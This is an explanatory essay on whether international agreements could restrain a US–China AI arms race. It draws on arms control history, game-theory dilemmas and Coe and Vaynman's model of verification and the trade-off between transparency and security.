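# Can an AI arms race be restrained by international agreement? The capabilities states will not give up, and what might still be limited

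## What does it mean to say that states will not limit the most important part of the AI race?

An arms race is a competition in which rival states build up their weapons, each largely because the other is doing so. Standard examples are the naval contest between Britain and Germany before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union. Scholars of international relations explain this pattern by the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival sees the new weapons as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. American officials now talk about artificial intelligence in much the same way. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) collect similar language from the vice president, the secretary of defense and senators of both parties in *The AI Race Isn’t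 Real*.

States have sometimes slowed such competitions by agreement, and the general name for this is arms control. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, use the term broadly. It takes in agreements about a weapon at any point from research to use in battle, and agreements about a single feature or application of it. What the agreements restrict varies a good deal:

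- **Spread.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aims to keep the underlying technology from states that lack the weapon.
- **Development and possession.** The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile them.
- **Numbers.** New START let the United States and Russia keep their strategic nuclear weapons and capped how many.
- **Use.** The protocol on blinding lasers forbids armies to employ lasers built to blind people permanently, and sets no limit on a laser's power.

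States sometimes limit weapons without a treaty. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which restrains exports of certain missiles, is not legally binding, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union both held back on anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status makes little difference to whether restraint lasts, and that fear of the other side responding in kind matters much more. They also regard arms control as the exception when states compete over weapons, so a failure to agree on AI would not necessarily be peculiar to AI.

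### Why AI fits the model badly

Most past agreements dealt with a recognisable object, such as a missile, a mine or a gas shell. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century powers declaring "No industrialization". Those powers did try to regulate particular industrial products, such as submarines and poison gas, with mixed results. Even particular AI products are hard to separate into civilian and military, because frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, combines both kinds of ability in the same software. For example, a model that writes good code for a bank may also be able to help an attacker break into one.

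Private companies also build most frontier AI, and their customers are mostly civilian. A government that accepted a limit on it would therefore give up some economic growth along with some military power. No government had to sacrifice growth when it gave up cluster munitions. A rival's capabilities are also hard to verify, because an autonomous weapon can look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and a software update can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one after inspectors leave.

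Some analysts conclude that arms control is the wrong tool for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, argues that the AI policy statements Washington and Beijing issued in July 2025 both wrongly treat AI as a class of weapons to count and cap. It says the real contest is industrial, over inputs such as talent, chip factories and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI, mostly from specialised chips in data centres). Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from the University of Pennsylvania, also concludes that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AI that could match humans across most mental work.

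The industrial side of AI also makes some limits possible, however. Talent is hard to cap, but chips are physical goods, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022. Lamberth and Scharre think a total ban on military AI is unworkable but still see room for limits on particular applications or on hardware.

### The claim, and a trap in it

Lamberth and Scharre draw a discouraging lesson from the historical record, that "arms control is most often successful for weapons that are not especially valuable." They contrast chemical weapons, which most of the world has renounced, with nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering but which their owners have kept. If the same holds for AI, governments will accept limits that require them to give up little and will keep competing over whatever they think decides their position against rivals. The capabilities they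 keep competing over can be called the "competitive core," though this is not an established term in the literature on arms control.

The prediction that states will not limit the core of the AI race becomes true by definition if "core" means whatever governments refuse to limit. No treaty could then count as evidence against it, because any capability a treaty covered would not count as core. A fair test requires first identifying what a government believes it depends on, from its budgets, military doctrine and officials' statements, and then checking whether that government has accepted a limit on it.

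Beliefs about which capabilities are indispensable also change. Many militaries regard AI as "game-changing", but Lamberth and Scharre suspect that this rhetoric exceeds what those militaries actually invest. They expect perceptions to become more realistic as militaries field AI systems. A capability that looks indispensable in one decade may look ordinary in the next, or the reverse.

### Wanting the capability, or fearing a cheat

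A government may reject a limit because it wants the capability whatever its rival does, or because it would go without if its rival did too but doubts that the rival will. To tell which, suppose the government is offered a pact that both sides are guaranteed to keep. It will sign if it had only feared being cheated, and still refuse if it wants the capability for its own sake.

American officials have expressed both motives. According to the AI Action Plan, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. Those benefits come from being ahead, and even perfect Chinese compliance with a treaty would not replace them. Vice President Vance expressed the other motive when he warned that if America paused, Americans might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which assumes that China would continue. Secretary of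 Defense Hegseth's view that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between AI systems and the people they serve could reflect either motive.

States have good reason to fear being cheated, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a theoretical paper on coordination failures, lists several grounds for that fear. No world authority can enforce an agreement. A state might secretly carry out a training run, the long computation that produces a model, and finished models are easy to copy. The first state to break the agreement also gains a lead because the others are holding back.

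Verification means gathering evidence about what another state is doing to judge whether it is keeping its word. It can ease a government's fear of being cheated, but a government that wants the capability itself has no reason to stop just because inspectors show that its rival has. Such a government might stop only if the capability became less valuable or more dangerous, or if it were offered something valuable in return. It is hard for outsiders to tell which motive is at work, because a government that simply wants the capability can always claim distrust, which is a more respectable reason.

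### Three situations

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives these motives a sharper form.

Two bakers on the same street would both like Sundays off. If both close, neither loses any trade, but if only one closes, the other takes its customers. Each therefore does better by opening, whatever the other does. So both open, though each would prefer that both closed. This is the prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, puts a defence minister in the same position over drones that can kill without human confirmation. If both states keep to a limit, they stay at rough parity, but a state that presses ahead alone gains a decisive advantage in the air. If both press ahead, they end up in an expensive and dangerous arms race.

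*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues in general terms that AI competition has this shape. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A state that slows down alone to work on safety therefore loses ground at once, while the harm from unsafe AI lies in the future. If both states slow down equally, and each values its own capability more than it minds the other's, both are less secure under this formula than if they had kept racing. Mutual restraint becomes attractive only if a state minds its rival's gains more than it values its own, or if it also counts the danger of unsafe AI, which the formula leaves out.

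The trust dilemma, or stag hunt, is more hopeful. Suppose two households share one village shop. Hoarding flour costs money and fills the cupboards, so neither wants to do it while the other buys normally. But if one hears that the other is stocking up, it had better do the same. Neither is tempted to exploit the other's restraint, and the only difficulty is what each expects the other to do. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, although the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.) They assume, as advocates of racing usually do, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. If so, they argue, a race invites war between great powers, loss of control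 over the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so a rational state should prefer to stop if its rival stops.

Sometimes a side prefers to race. Two colleagues who want the same promotion would each rather compete for it than agree that neither will apply, since under that agreement nobody gets the job. Similarly, a government that expects to win, or that values the economic gains from AI above any danger, would rather race than join a pact, however well inspected.

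Verification is irrelevant to the colleagues, and the households need it only for reassurance. The bakers need more because each would gain by cheating. Each must be able to see when the other's lights are on and open in time to win the customers back.

Whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on what leaders believe, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. When leaders expect little harm from losing control and the two states are nearly level, both race. As the expected harm rises, the game can become a trust dilemma, and if it rises far enough, both pause without needing any assurance. The paper also finds a case that none of the everyday examples captures, in which the state that is ahead pauses out of caution and the one behind races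 to catch up. People who disagree about which dilemma applies therefore mostly disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be and how much the winner would gain. The answer may also differ between parts of AI. *GT-HarmBench* classifies races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### The parties, and where they stood in December 2026

The United States and China matter most because their companies lead the development of frontier AI by a wide margin, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* observes. The American companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. Any limit would have to reach these companies through their governments. Russia also matters because it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, uses drones in Ukraine that can pick out and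 destroy targets without explicit human permission, and can block the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which proceed by consensus. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused in November 2026 to let the word "negotiate" into the final report of those talks.

In early December 2026, no international agreement limited how capable an AI system any of these states could build, and New START had expired in February with nothing to replace it, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) records. The United States and China had only a dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents and, according to the American account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), an understanding that no major military operation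 should begin without human involvement.

### Is it a race at all?

Several writers reject the word "race". In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what the competitors were racing towards, since machine learning is a toolbox for everything from recognising objects to composing symphonies. They also thought that AI was not a strategic weapon and would improve existing forces only incrementally for the foreseeable future. That forecast looks dated now that drones select their own targets in Ukraine, but their question about what the race is towards has held up better.

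Arbel and Tokson point out that the space race ended with a Moon landing, whereas AI has no such end point. Competitors also catch up with AI leaders. OpenAI kept its methods quiet when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. The Chinese firm DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because those depend on factories and craft knowledge that nobody can download.

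The lack of a finish line does little to undermine the idea of an arms race in the ordinary sense, since the American and Soviet nuclear build-ups had none either. Leaks matter more, because if a lead lasts only a few months, states have less reason to want a capability for the sake of the lead. That weakens one of their two motives for refusing a limit. The exception is AI that speeds up its own improvement, which might turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would compound in that way. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of this self-improvement may already be visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers.

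Rendall and colleagues also question the word "race" because China may not be racing. They do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public conduct to suggest that it is rushing to build superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese bid for dominance through superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some evidence points the other way. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion, though a company's roadmap is not state policy. Washington has acted inconsistently. It allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, then tightened its chip restrictions again in November 2026.

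Rendall and colleagues worry, as Arbel and Tokson do, that talk of a race could start one. If China is not racing, the two countries are more like the households at the village shop than the bakers, and each American declaration that the race is on gives Beijing a reason to start racing.

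## Why do states accept limits on some weapons and refuse them on others?

Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them slightly more common than wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on losers, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so rivals freely accepted fewer limits than the total suggests. Some scholars think that whether states accept a limit depends on the weapon, and others think it depends on relations between the states that own it.

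### Is the weapon worth keeping?

Lamberth and Scharre think an agreement to limit a weapon is most likely to succeed when it is both desirable and feasible. A government decides whether a limit is desirable by weighing the weapon's military value against its "horribleness", their term for cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability.

A weapon's military value matters most in whether states accept limits on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reviews earlier work by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Both found that governments resist limits hardest when a weapon can do something no other weapon can. Governments lost little by banning lasers that blind permanently, because their armies may still use lasers that dazzle soldiers temporarily.

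States may ban a weapon because it is horrific if it adds little to an army's strength. Governments have banned weapons that injure with fragments X-rays do not show, such as splinters of glass. Surgeons struggle to remove these fragments, and a bullet that leaves them in the body wins no more battles than an ordinary one. Fear of a weapon's political effects can also lead to limits. Medieval popes banned the crossbow, which threatened the existing order, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space, where they might have set off a costly arms race or tempted one side to strike first.

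A limit that everyone wants can still fail. It helps if the rule is clear. "No gas" is easy to understand, whereas the 1907 Hague Convention forbade the bombing only of "undefended" cities, and its drafters did not foresee how poorly any city could defend itself against bombers. Armed forces must also be able to obey the rule. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both held back from bombing each other's cities. But in August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. The restraint ended when Britain bombed Berlin in return and Hitler ordered the Blitz.

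Each side also needs some way to see what the other is doing. Satellites could monitor compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles, but a state can make poison gas in secret, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for inspections. Finally, a few states can reach agreement more easily than many. The American and Soviet treaties had complicated rules, which often cause an agreement to fail, but only two governments had to accept them.

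Lamberth and Scharre use this weighing of value against horror to explain why states kept nuclear weapons and renounced chemical ones. Nuclear weapons give their owners a political power that nothing else provides, but gas still has military value. CNAS points out that even the threat of it forces enemy troops into masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and shoot straight. Most armies have decided that this advantage is not worth the suffering, or the gas attacks they would face in return. Governments that expected no such retaliation have shown less restraint. Syria's Bashar al-Assad used gas on his own people, and Germany used it extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could respond with gas.

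### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray thought that arms controllers paid too much attention to weapons and too little to politics. In *House of Cards* (1992) he concluded that arms control is "either impossible or unimportant", a judgement that Payne (2020) quotes in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. States arm because they are political enemies, and Gray argued that the antagonism that creates the need for arms control "is the very reason why arms control must fail". He called this the arms control paradox. As states become more hostile, they have more need of a limit, but each also wants its weapons more. If the hostility fades, a limit becomes easy to agree, but by then neither state has much to fear from the other. The United States, for example, has no need of an arms treaty with Britain or France, as Trachtenberg (2025) notes in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*.

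In a 1982 essay that his institute reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Gray disputed the belief, common in the 1960s and 1970s, that the Soviet Union built weapons in response to American ones and would stop if America stopped. He argued that Soviet programmes followed the state's five-year plans. Moscow responded to the overall level of American defence spending, but much less to any single weapon, so cancelling one would have changed little. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build". Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, finds the same pattern after the Cold War, when the United States cut its nuclear forces and stopped testing warheads while China began a major nuclear build-up.

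These cases count against the idea that one side can end a race by setting an example, but they are weaker evidence against agreements that bind both sides. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis sets out the opposing premise that hostile states almost always have some military interests in common. Two enemies may both prefer peace and still go to war because each fears that the other is about to strike first. Both would then be safer if neither could gain by a surprise attack, and they can recognize this while remaining hostile. But Jervis conceded an important point to Gray's side when he credited the unprecedented progress of arms control in the late 1980s mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev.

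In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) answer Gray with examples from periods of both good and bad relations. They write that the first US–Soviet strategic arms agreement, in 1972, came during a thaw, while the two sides negotiated the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty amid tension. But Gorbachev was in power when the INF Treaty was signed, so Gray's supporters can attribute it to better relations.

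The ABM Treaty is harder for them to explain, because the two governments that signed it were enemies and missile defence was important. Gray replied that the treaty suited Moscow because it closed off a competition in high technology. Trachtenberg adds that the largest Soviet build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces came after the signing. But if Gray is right, a hostile state will accept a limit that suits it. Trachtenberg claims only that agreements with adversaries are either impossible or unlikely to serve American interests, which is weaker than Gray's claim. The paradox conflates whether rivals can reach an agreement with whether the United States benefits from it.

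### How enemies come to sign

Rivals can sign the same treaty for different reasons, as Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control*. People who blame wars on militarism and the arms industry want treaties to shrink arsenals (disarmament). Those who blame weapons that reward a first strike want to restrict those weapons (stability). Those who blame aggressive states want a treaty to leave the peaceful side stronger (advantage). Maurer finds that successful agreements have served more than one of these aims.

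Two rivals can each gain an advantage from the same treaty if they gain in different places. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home. Rivals can also gain at different times, if one wants relief now and the other expects to be in a stronger position later.

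Different US officials pursued these aims through the ABM Treaty. Melvin Laird, President Nixon's defence secretary, and his deputy David Packard believed that American electronics would produce far better missile defences than the Soviets could build. In 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen major sites. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted a ban because they thought missile defences would upset the balance with Moscow. Then the Senate split 50–50 over the first phase, which survived only on the vice president's vote. Laird and Packard decided that Congress would not pay for twelve sites any time soon, and began to support a strict cap that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had approved for the United States.

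When Congress later seemed more generous, they pushed for a four-to-one American advantage in sites. Nixon settled for two each. But the treaty permitted research, some testing and withdrawal, so the Pentagon could regard it as a pause while American technology improved. Maurer's account rests on American records. Soviet documents are scarce, so Moscow's aims are less certain.

According to Vaynman's book, governments are most likely to sign formal agreements when they think the odds that a rival has strong reasons to cheat are close to even. A government that is 90 per cent sure its rival has such reasons will not sign anything. If it is 90 per cent sure of the opposite, it can rely on informal restraint and avoid the burden of monitoring, which includes exposing its own secrets.

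Vaynman thinks that upheaval in a rival's domestic politics often makes a government unsure how that rival will behave. Governments that used to rely on each other's restraint may then want a written agreement with some light reporting. Governments that had seen no point in negotiating may risk an agreement for the first time, but only with intrusive monitoring. If Vaynman is right, Gray accurately described states that trust each other and states that distrust each other, but left out states that are unsure of each other.

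Vaynman's opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal meant for American policy. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December. Vaynman admits that precise accounts of Soviet thinking are scarce, so her description of the Soviet side is partly inference. Her theory is about when rivals sign agreements and how closely they monitor each other, but it does not predict which weapons they will limit.

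Even when a deal would benefit both sides, neither may want to propose it. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that the side that looks eager invites demands for concessions on other disputes. Leaders may also see little harm in having no agreement. The danger of nuclear war was not vivid to Cold War governments until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Weisiger sees no comparable event since relations among today's great powers soured.

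### What keeps a limit in force

Once war begins, no court or police force can make the enemy keep its promises. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) examines how enemies treated each other in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. It rates each side's conduct towards each enemy on nine matters, including gas, bombing, prisoners and civilians. Of the 947 ratings based on evidence about the war in question, researchers found no violations in 41 per cent and minor or infrequent violations in 32 per cent. Major violations were frequent in 21 per cent, and in the remaining 6 per cent they were so common that the rule had effectively ceased to exist.

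Enemies tended to behave alike. On a four-level scale of compliance, the two sides were at the same level in more than half of the comparisons and within one level of each other in over 90 per cent. Their conduct was more closely linked when both had ratified the relevant treaty, which suggests that a treaty helps because each side then knows what the other will treat as a breach. One side rarely behaved well while the other frequently committed major violations. When this happened, the better-behaved side usually had little means of retaliating.

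This pattern is consistent with the idea that fear of retaliation makes states comply, but does not prove it. The ratings cover whole wars, so they cannot show who broke a rule first and who responded. When both sides complied, each may have been following its own standards. Morrow also found that responses seldom matched the original violation closely enough to count as tit-for-tat.

Compliance was best on chemical and biological weapons and worst on the treatment of civilians. Morrow attributes the difference to who can break each rule. Soldiers cannot use gas unless their commanders issue it, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. The enemy may mistake such a crime for official policy and retaliate, and restraint then breaks down even though neither government wanted it to. So compliance on gas may have been good partly because commanders control its use, as well as because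 its military value is modest.

Retaliation can protect only some kinds of limit. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, a comment on the book that grew out of this research, explains that states comply when the enemy's retaliation would cost them more than they gain by cheating. A state that would still gain if both sides ignored the rule has no such reason to keep it, much like a government that wants a capability whatever its rival does. Morrow's evidence concerns conduct during war, whereas in peacetime states usually retaliate against a rival that builds a forbidden weapon by building one too, which is much slower.

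### Do states limit only unimportant weapons?

The answer depends partly on when one judges a weapon's importance. Judging it after the agreement favours the sceptics, because a ban can make a weapon less important. Armies stop developing it and planning around it, and public disgust may grow. Gas now looks easy for armies to do without, but Germany first used it on a large scale in the First World War hoping to win with it. Armies learned its drawbacks during that war, before the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned its use, so experience as well as the ban lowered its value.

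Maurer's account of the ABM Treaty lets us judge instead how much officials valued a weapon before they agreed to limit it. Laird and Packard prized missile defence before the negotiations began, and the United States limited it anyway. Sceptics can reply, with some force, that Congress valued it less and that the Pentagon gave up only what it could not get the money to build. But when a state's own officials disagree like this, it is hard to say what "the state" considers important.

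Nuclear weapons are a stronger counterexample to the sceptics' claim that states limit only unimportant weapons. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit them several times, from the first strategic arms agreement to New START, though everyone regards them as important. The record better supports the narrower claim that states rarely give up a weapon they consider vital but may accept a ceiling that leaves them enough of it.

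Refuting this narrower claim would require an example of a government that gave up a weapon it had considered vital before talks began, while it could still afford to build it, and kept its word while its rival remained dangerous. The weapon must not already have been going out of date, since a state loses little by giving up an obsolete weapon. The ABM Treaty does not meet these conditions because Congress was unwilling to pay for the full system, and the nuclear agreements do not meet them because both sides kept their arsenals.

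The later history of missile defence also suggests that a weapon's importance to a state can change. The United States accepted tight limits on missile defence for thirty years, then left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against states such as North Korea. Egel and Vaynman report that American negotiators have since treated missile defence as almost non-negotiable, even though repeated studies have found it to be of limited use.

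## Why does checking compliance decide so many cases?

Two governments that both want a limit can still fail to agree on one, because neither will sign unless it can tell whether the other is complying. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this need to check is the main obstacle to arms control.

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2 per cent of the world's economic output. A state that arms can demand more from its rivals because it would do better in a war against them. But the rivals could agree to the same concessions without anyone buying the weapons, and share the savings. Since that bargain would leave both sides better off, it is puzzling that states so seldom make it.

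The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government can remove this fear by letting its rival send inspectors. Enough inspectors in enough places would detect cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other. This leaves the question of why governments keep inspectors out.

Access that would prove a state's compliance may also show its rival how to defeat it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A man suspected of stealing his neighbour's bicycle faces a similar problem. He could let her search his house, but she would also learn where he keeps his valuables and which window does not lock. If he thinks she might use that knowledge, he may refuse the search even though he is innocent.

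### Deals that need no inspectors

In the model, two states, A and B, are in dispute over something they could divide, such as territory. B could build a new weapon, and A wants to prevent this. In each period A either offers B a share or acts against B at some loss to itself, for example by invading, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. If B accepts the offer, it then decides whether to work on the weapon in secret. The work may fail, and A may not notice it.

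Without a deal, B works on the weapon, and A either puts up with this or fights or arms in response. Under a deal, A gives B a larger share for as long as it sees no sign of cheating. This can work without inspectors if A's spies and satellites are good enough, and the condition is:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

- **δ** (delta) is the weight a state gives to benefits one period away, compared with benefits now.
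- **λ** (lambda) is the chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon.
- **τ** (tau) is the chance that A detects the work if it has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the surplus, meaning the value the deal saves the two sides together by sparing them the cost of arming or war.
- **k** is what one period of work costs B.
- **W** is what B can expect once it has the weapon.
- **V** is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends, so W − V is the prize for cheating successfully.

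The left side is the punishment B risks, which is losing the reward A gives it for complying. The most A can offer as a reward is S. A withdraws the reward if it learns of the cheating, either because the work succeeds and B reveals the weapon to gain bargaining power, or because the work fails and A detects it. The combined chance is λ + τ(1−λ). The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost. The deal holds if the left side is at least as large as the right.

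Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the paper, that δ is 0.9, λ is 0.2 and k is 0.1. A dispute worth one unit per period is then worth 10 units over all periods to come. Let conflict leave A with 7.5 and B with 1, and destroy the other 1.5, so that S is 1.5. If the weapon would raise B's expected value to 4, the prize W − V is 3. The right side is then 0.44 and the left side is 0.27 + 1.08τ. The deal therefore holds if A has at least about a 16 per cent chance of detecting the work in each period, which even a fairly poor intelligence service might manage.

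If the weapon would instead give B 9.5, the prize is 8.5 and the right side rises to 1.43. The left side cannot exceed 1.35, even if A is certain to detect the work. No deal is possible because B has a one-in-five chance of finishing the weapon before A can respond, and the prize is large enough to justify taking that chance.

Coe and Vaynman exclude this case by assuming that periods are short, so B can get little done before A reacts. If each period were a tenth as long, and λ and k a tenth as large, a detection chance of about 9 per cent per period would be enough even for the larger prize. Their conclusions are therefore less reliable for any weapon that a state could finish before its rival had time to respond.

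The formula also helps to explain why the nuclear powers have accepted ceilings on their arsenals more readily than abolition. A few hidden warheads matter much less if each side may keep a hundred than if each has promised to keep none, so a ceiling needs less checking. A state with experienced nuclear engineers needs more checking, because it could build a bomb quickly. Warships are easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because a foreign agent can see a warship in a dockyard and tell it apart from a civilian ship.

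### What inspectors give away

If A's own intelligence is not good enough, B can admit inspectors. The earlier formula must then hold with the better detection chance that inspectors provide, and with S and V adjusted for what A could do to B while the inspectors are there. Coe and Vaynman call this need for good enough detection the transparency requirement. The deal must also meet a security requirement, which in simplified symbols is:

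1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)C] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

Here M is what A can expect from a conflict in which it exploits what its inspectors have learned. C is what B can expect if it throws the inspectors out, tries to build the weapon and fails. The right side is the whole value of the dispute, which is 10 in the example. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal, including the 1 unit at stake in the current period. If the left side is larger, no division of the dispute's value can keep both states in the deal.

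When the weapon is worth 4 to B, this condition holds as long as M is no more than about 8.5. A could expect 7.5 from conflict before any inspectors arrived, so the condition still holds if inspections help A's military planners a little. If they help much more than that, A will do better to attack than to keep rewarding B. B can foresee this and will refuse the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed no militarily useful information, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting the weapon. A deal becomes impossible when the least access that would satisfy one state is more than the other can safely allow.

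The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else inspectors would see. Plants that make uranium or plutonium for bombs are large, few and slow. Turning that material into a bomb is quick, needs little space and can pass for ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors looking for this work might need to visit many military bases. Coe and Vaynman think this is why the nuclear deal with Iran required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Critics objected to the gap, but Iran had reason to fear that visits to its bases would give the United States a list of targets.

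### Iraq's palaces

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors went to Iraq to check that it was giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspections until the United States invaded in 2003. Both governments would have been better off if Iraq had proved it had disarmed.

American intelligence could not determine from outside whether Iraq was still pursuing nuclear and biological weapons. Iraq had concealed much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. American analysts concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but they reasoned that a government so good at hiding things would leave little to find.

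Inspectors could have found out, but the United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these, and captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

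Coe and Vaynman argue that a large enough inspection team could have proved that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, as the Iraq Survey Group did after the invasion. Some scholars argue that no inspection could have proved this. The Survey Group worked in a country whose government had already fallen, and no ruler would grant inspectors that kind of access.

Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. The recordings are good evidence that fear for the regime drove Iraq's obstruction, but the conclusion about the war is less certain. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to dislike permanent inspection. Washington wanted Saddam gone and might not have settled for proof that he had disarmed.

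### Britain's bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count with the help of spies and newspapers, but they never agreed to limit armies or air forces. A country with conscription could call up trained men at short notice, and a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers.

Inspections offered a partial solution. Allied teams had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France believed that the supervision had worked. But the work was difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) reports that many of Germany's 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods, and that one firm produced artillery under the guise of railway development. Inspectors had to keep making surprise visits, which Germany tolerated because it had lost the war.

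France wanted similar inspections in any general agreement on armies or aircraft, and Britain refused. Coe and Vaynman quote British government papers that show why. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and that this was tolerable only while other countries did not know. The following year the minister in charge of the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France against Germany, and inspectors would have shown the French how little that promise was worth. American officials similarly worried that Japan would learn the state of their defences in the Philippines.

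These papers were internal, so they are better evidence of motive than public speeches. They also show that a state may have more to fear from inspectors when it is weak than when it is hiding a forbidden weapon.

### The Cold War

As early as 1951, the CIA noted in an estimate that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union made much the same point in a 1959 proposal to the United Nations.

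For most of the Cold War, the United States demanded inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. But Coe and Vaynman report in the online appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted the moral high ground.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspectors to check. The Soviets rejected the inspections, and American officials privately concluded that they could not accept them either. In 1972 the two sides signed SALT I, the first strategic arms agreement, which had a similar aim but no inspectors. By then American analysts could count missile silos in satellite photographs, so the negotiators limited silos and submarines instead of missiles.

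Better satellites are not the only possible explanation. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union behind in numbers of weapons, which gave it another reason to refuse. Vaynman and Volpe explain the same change differently. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles sat in hardened silos and the space rockets looked quite different, so photographs could now distinguish them. The two explanations are compatible, but one success is not enough to tell how much each change contributed.

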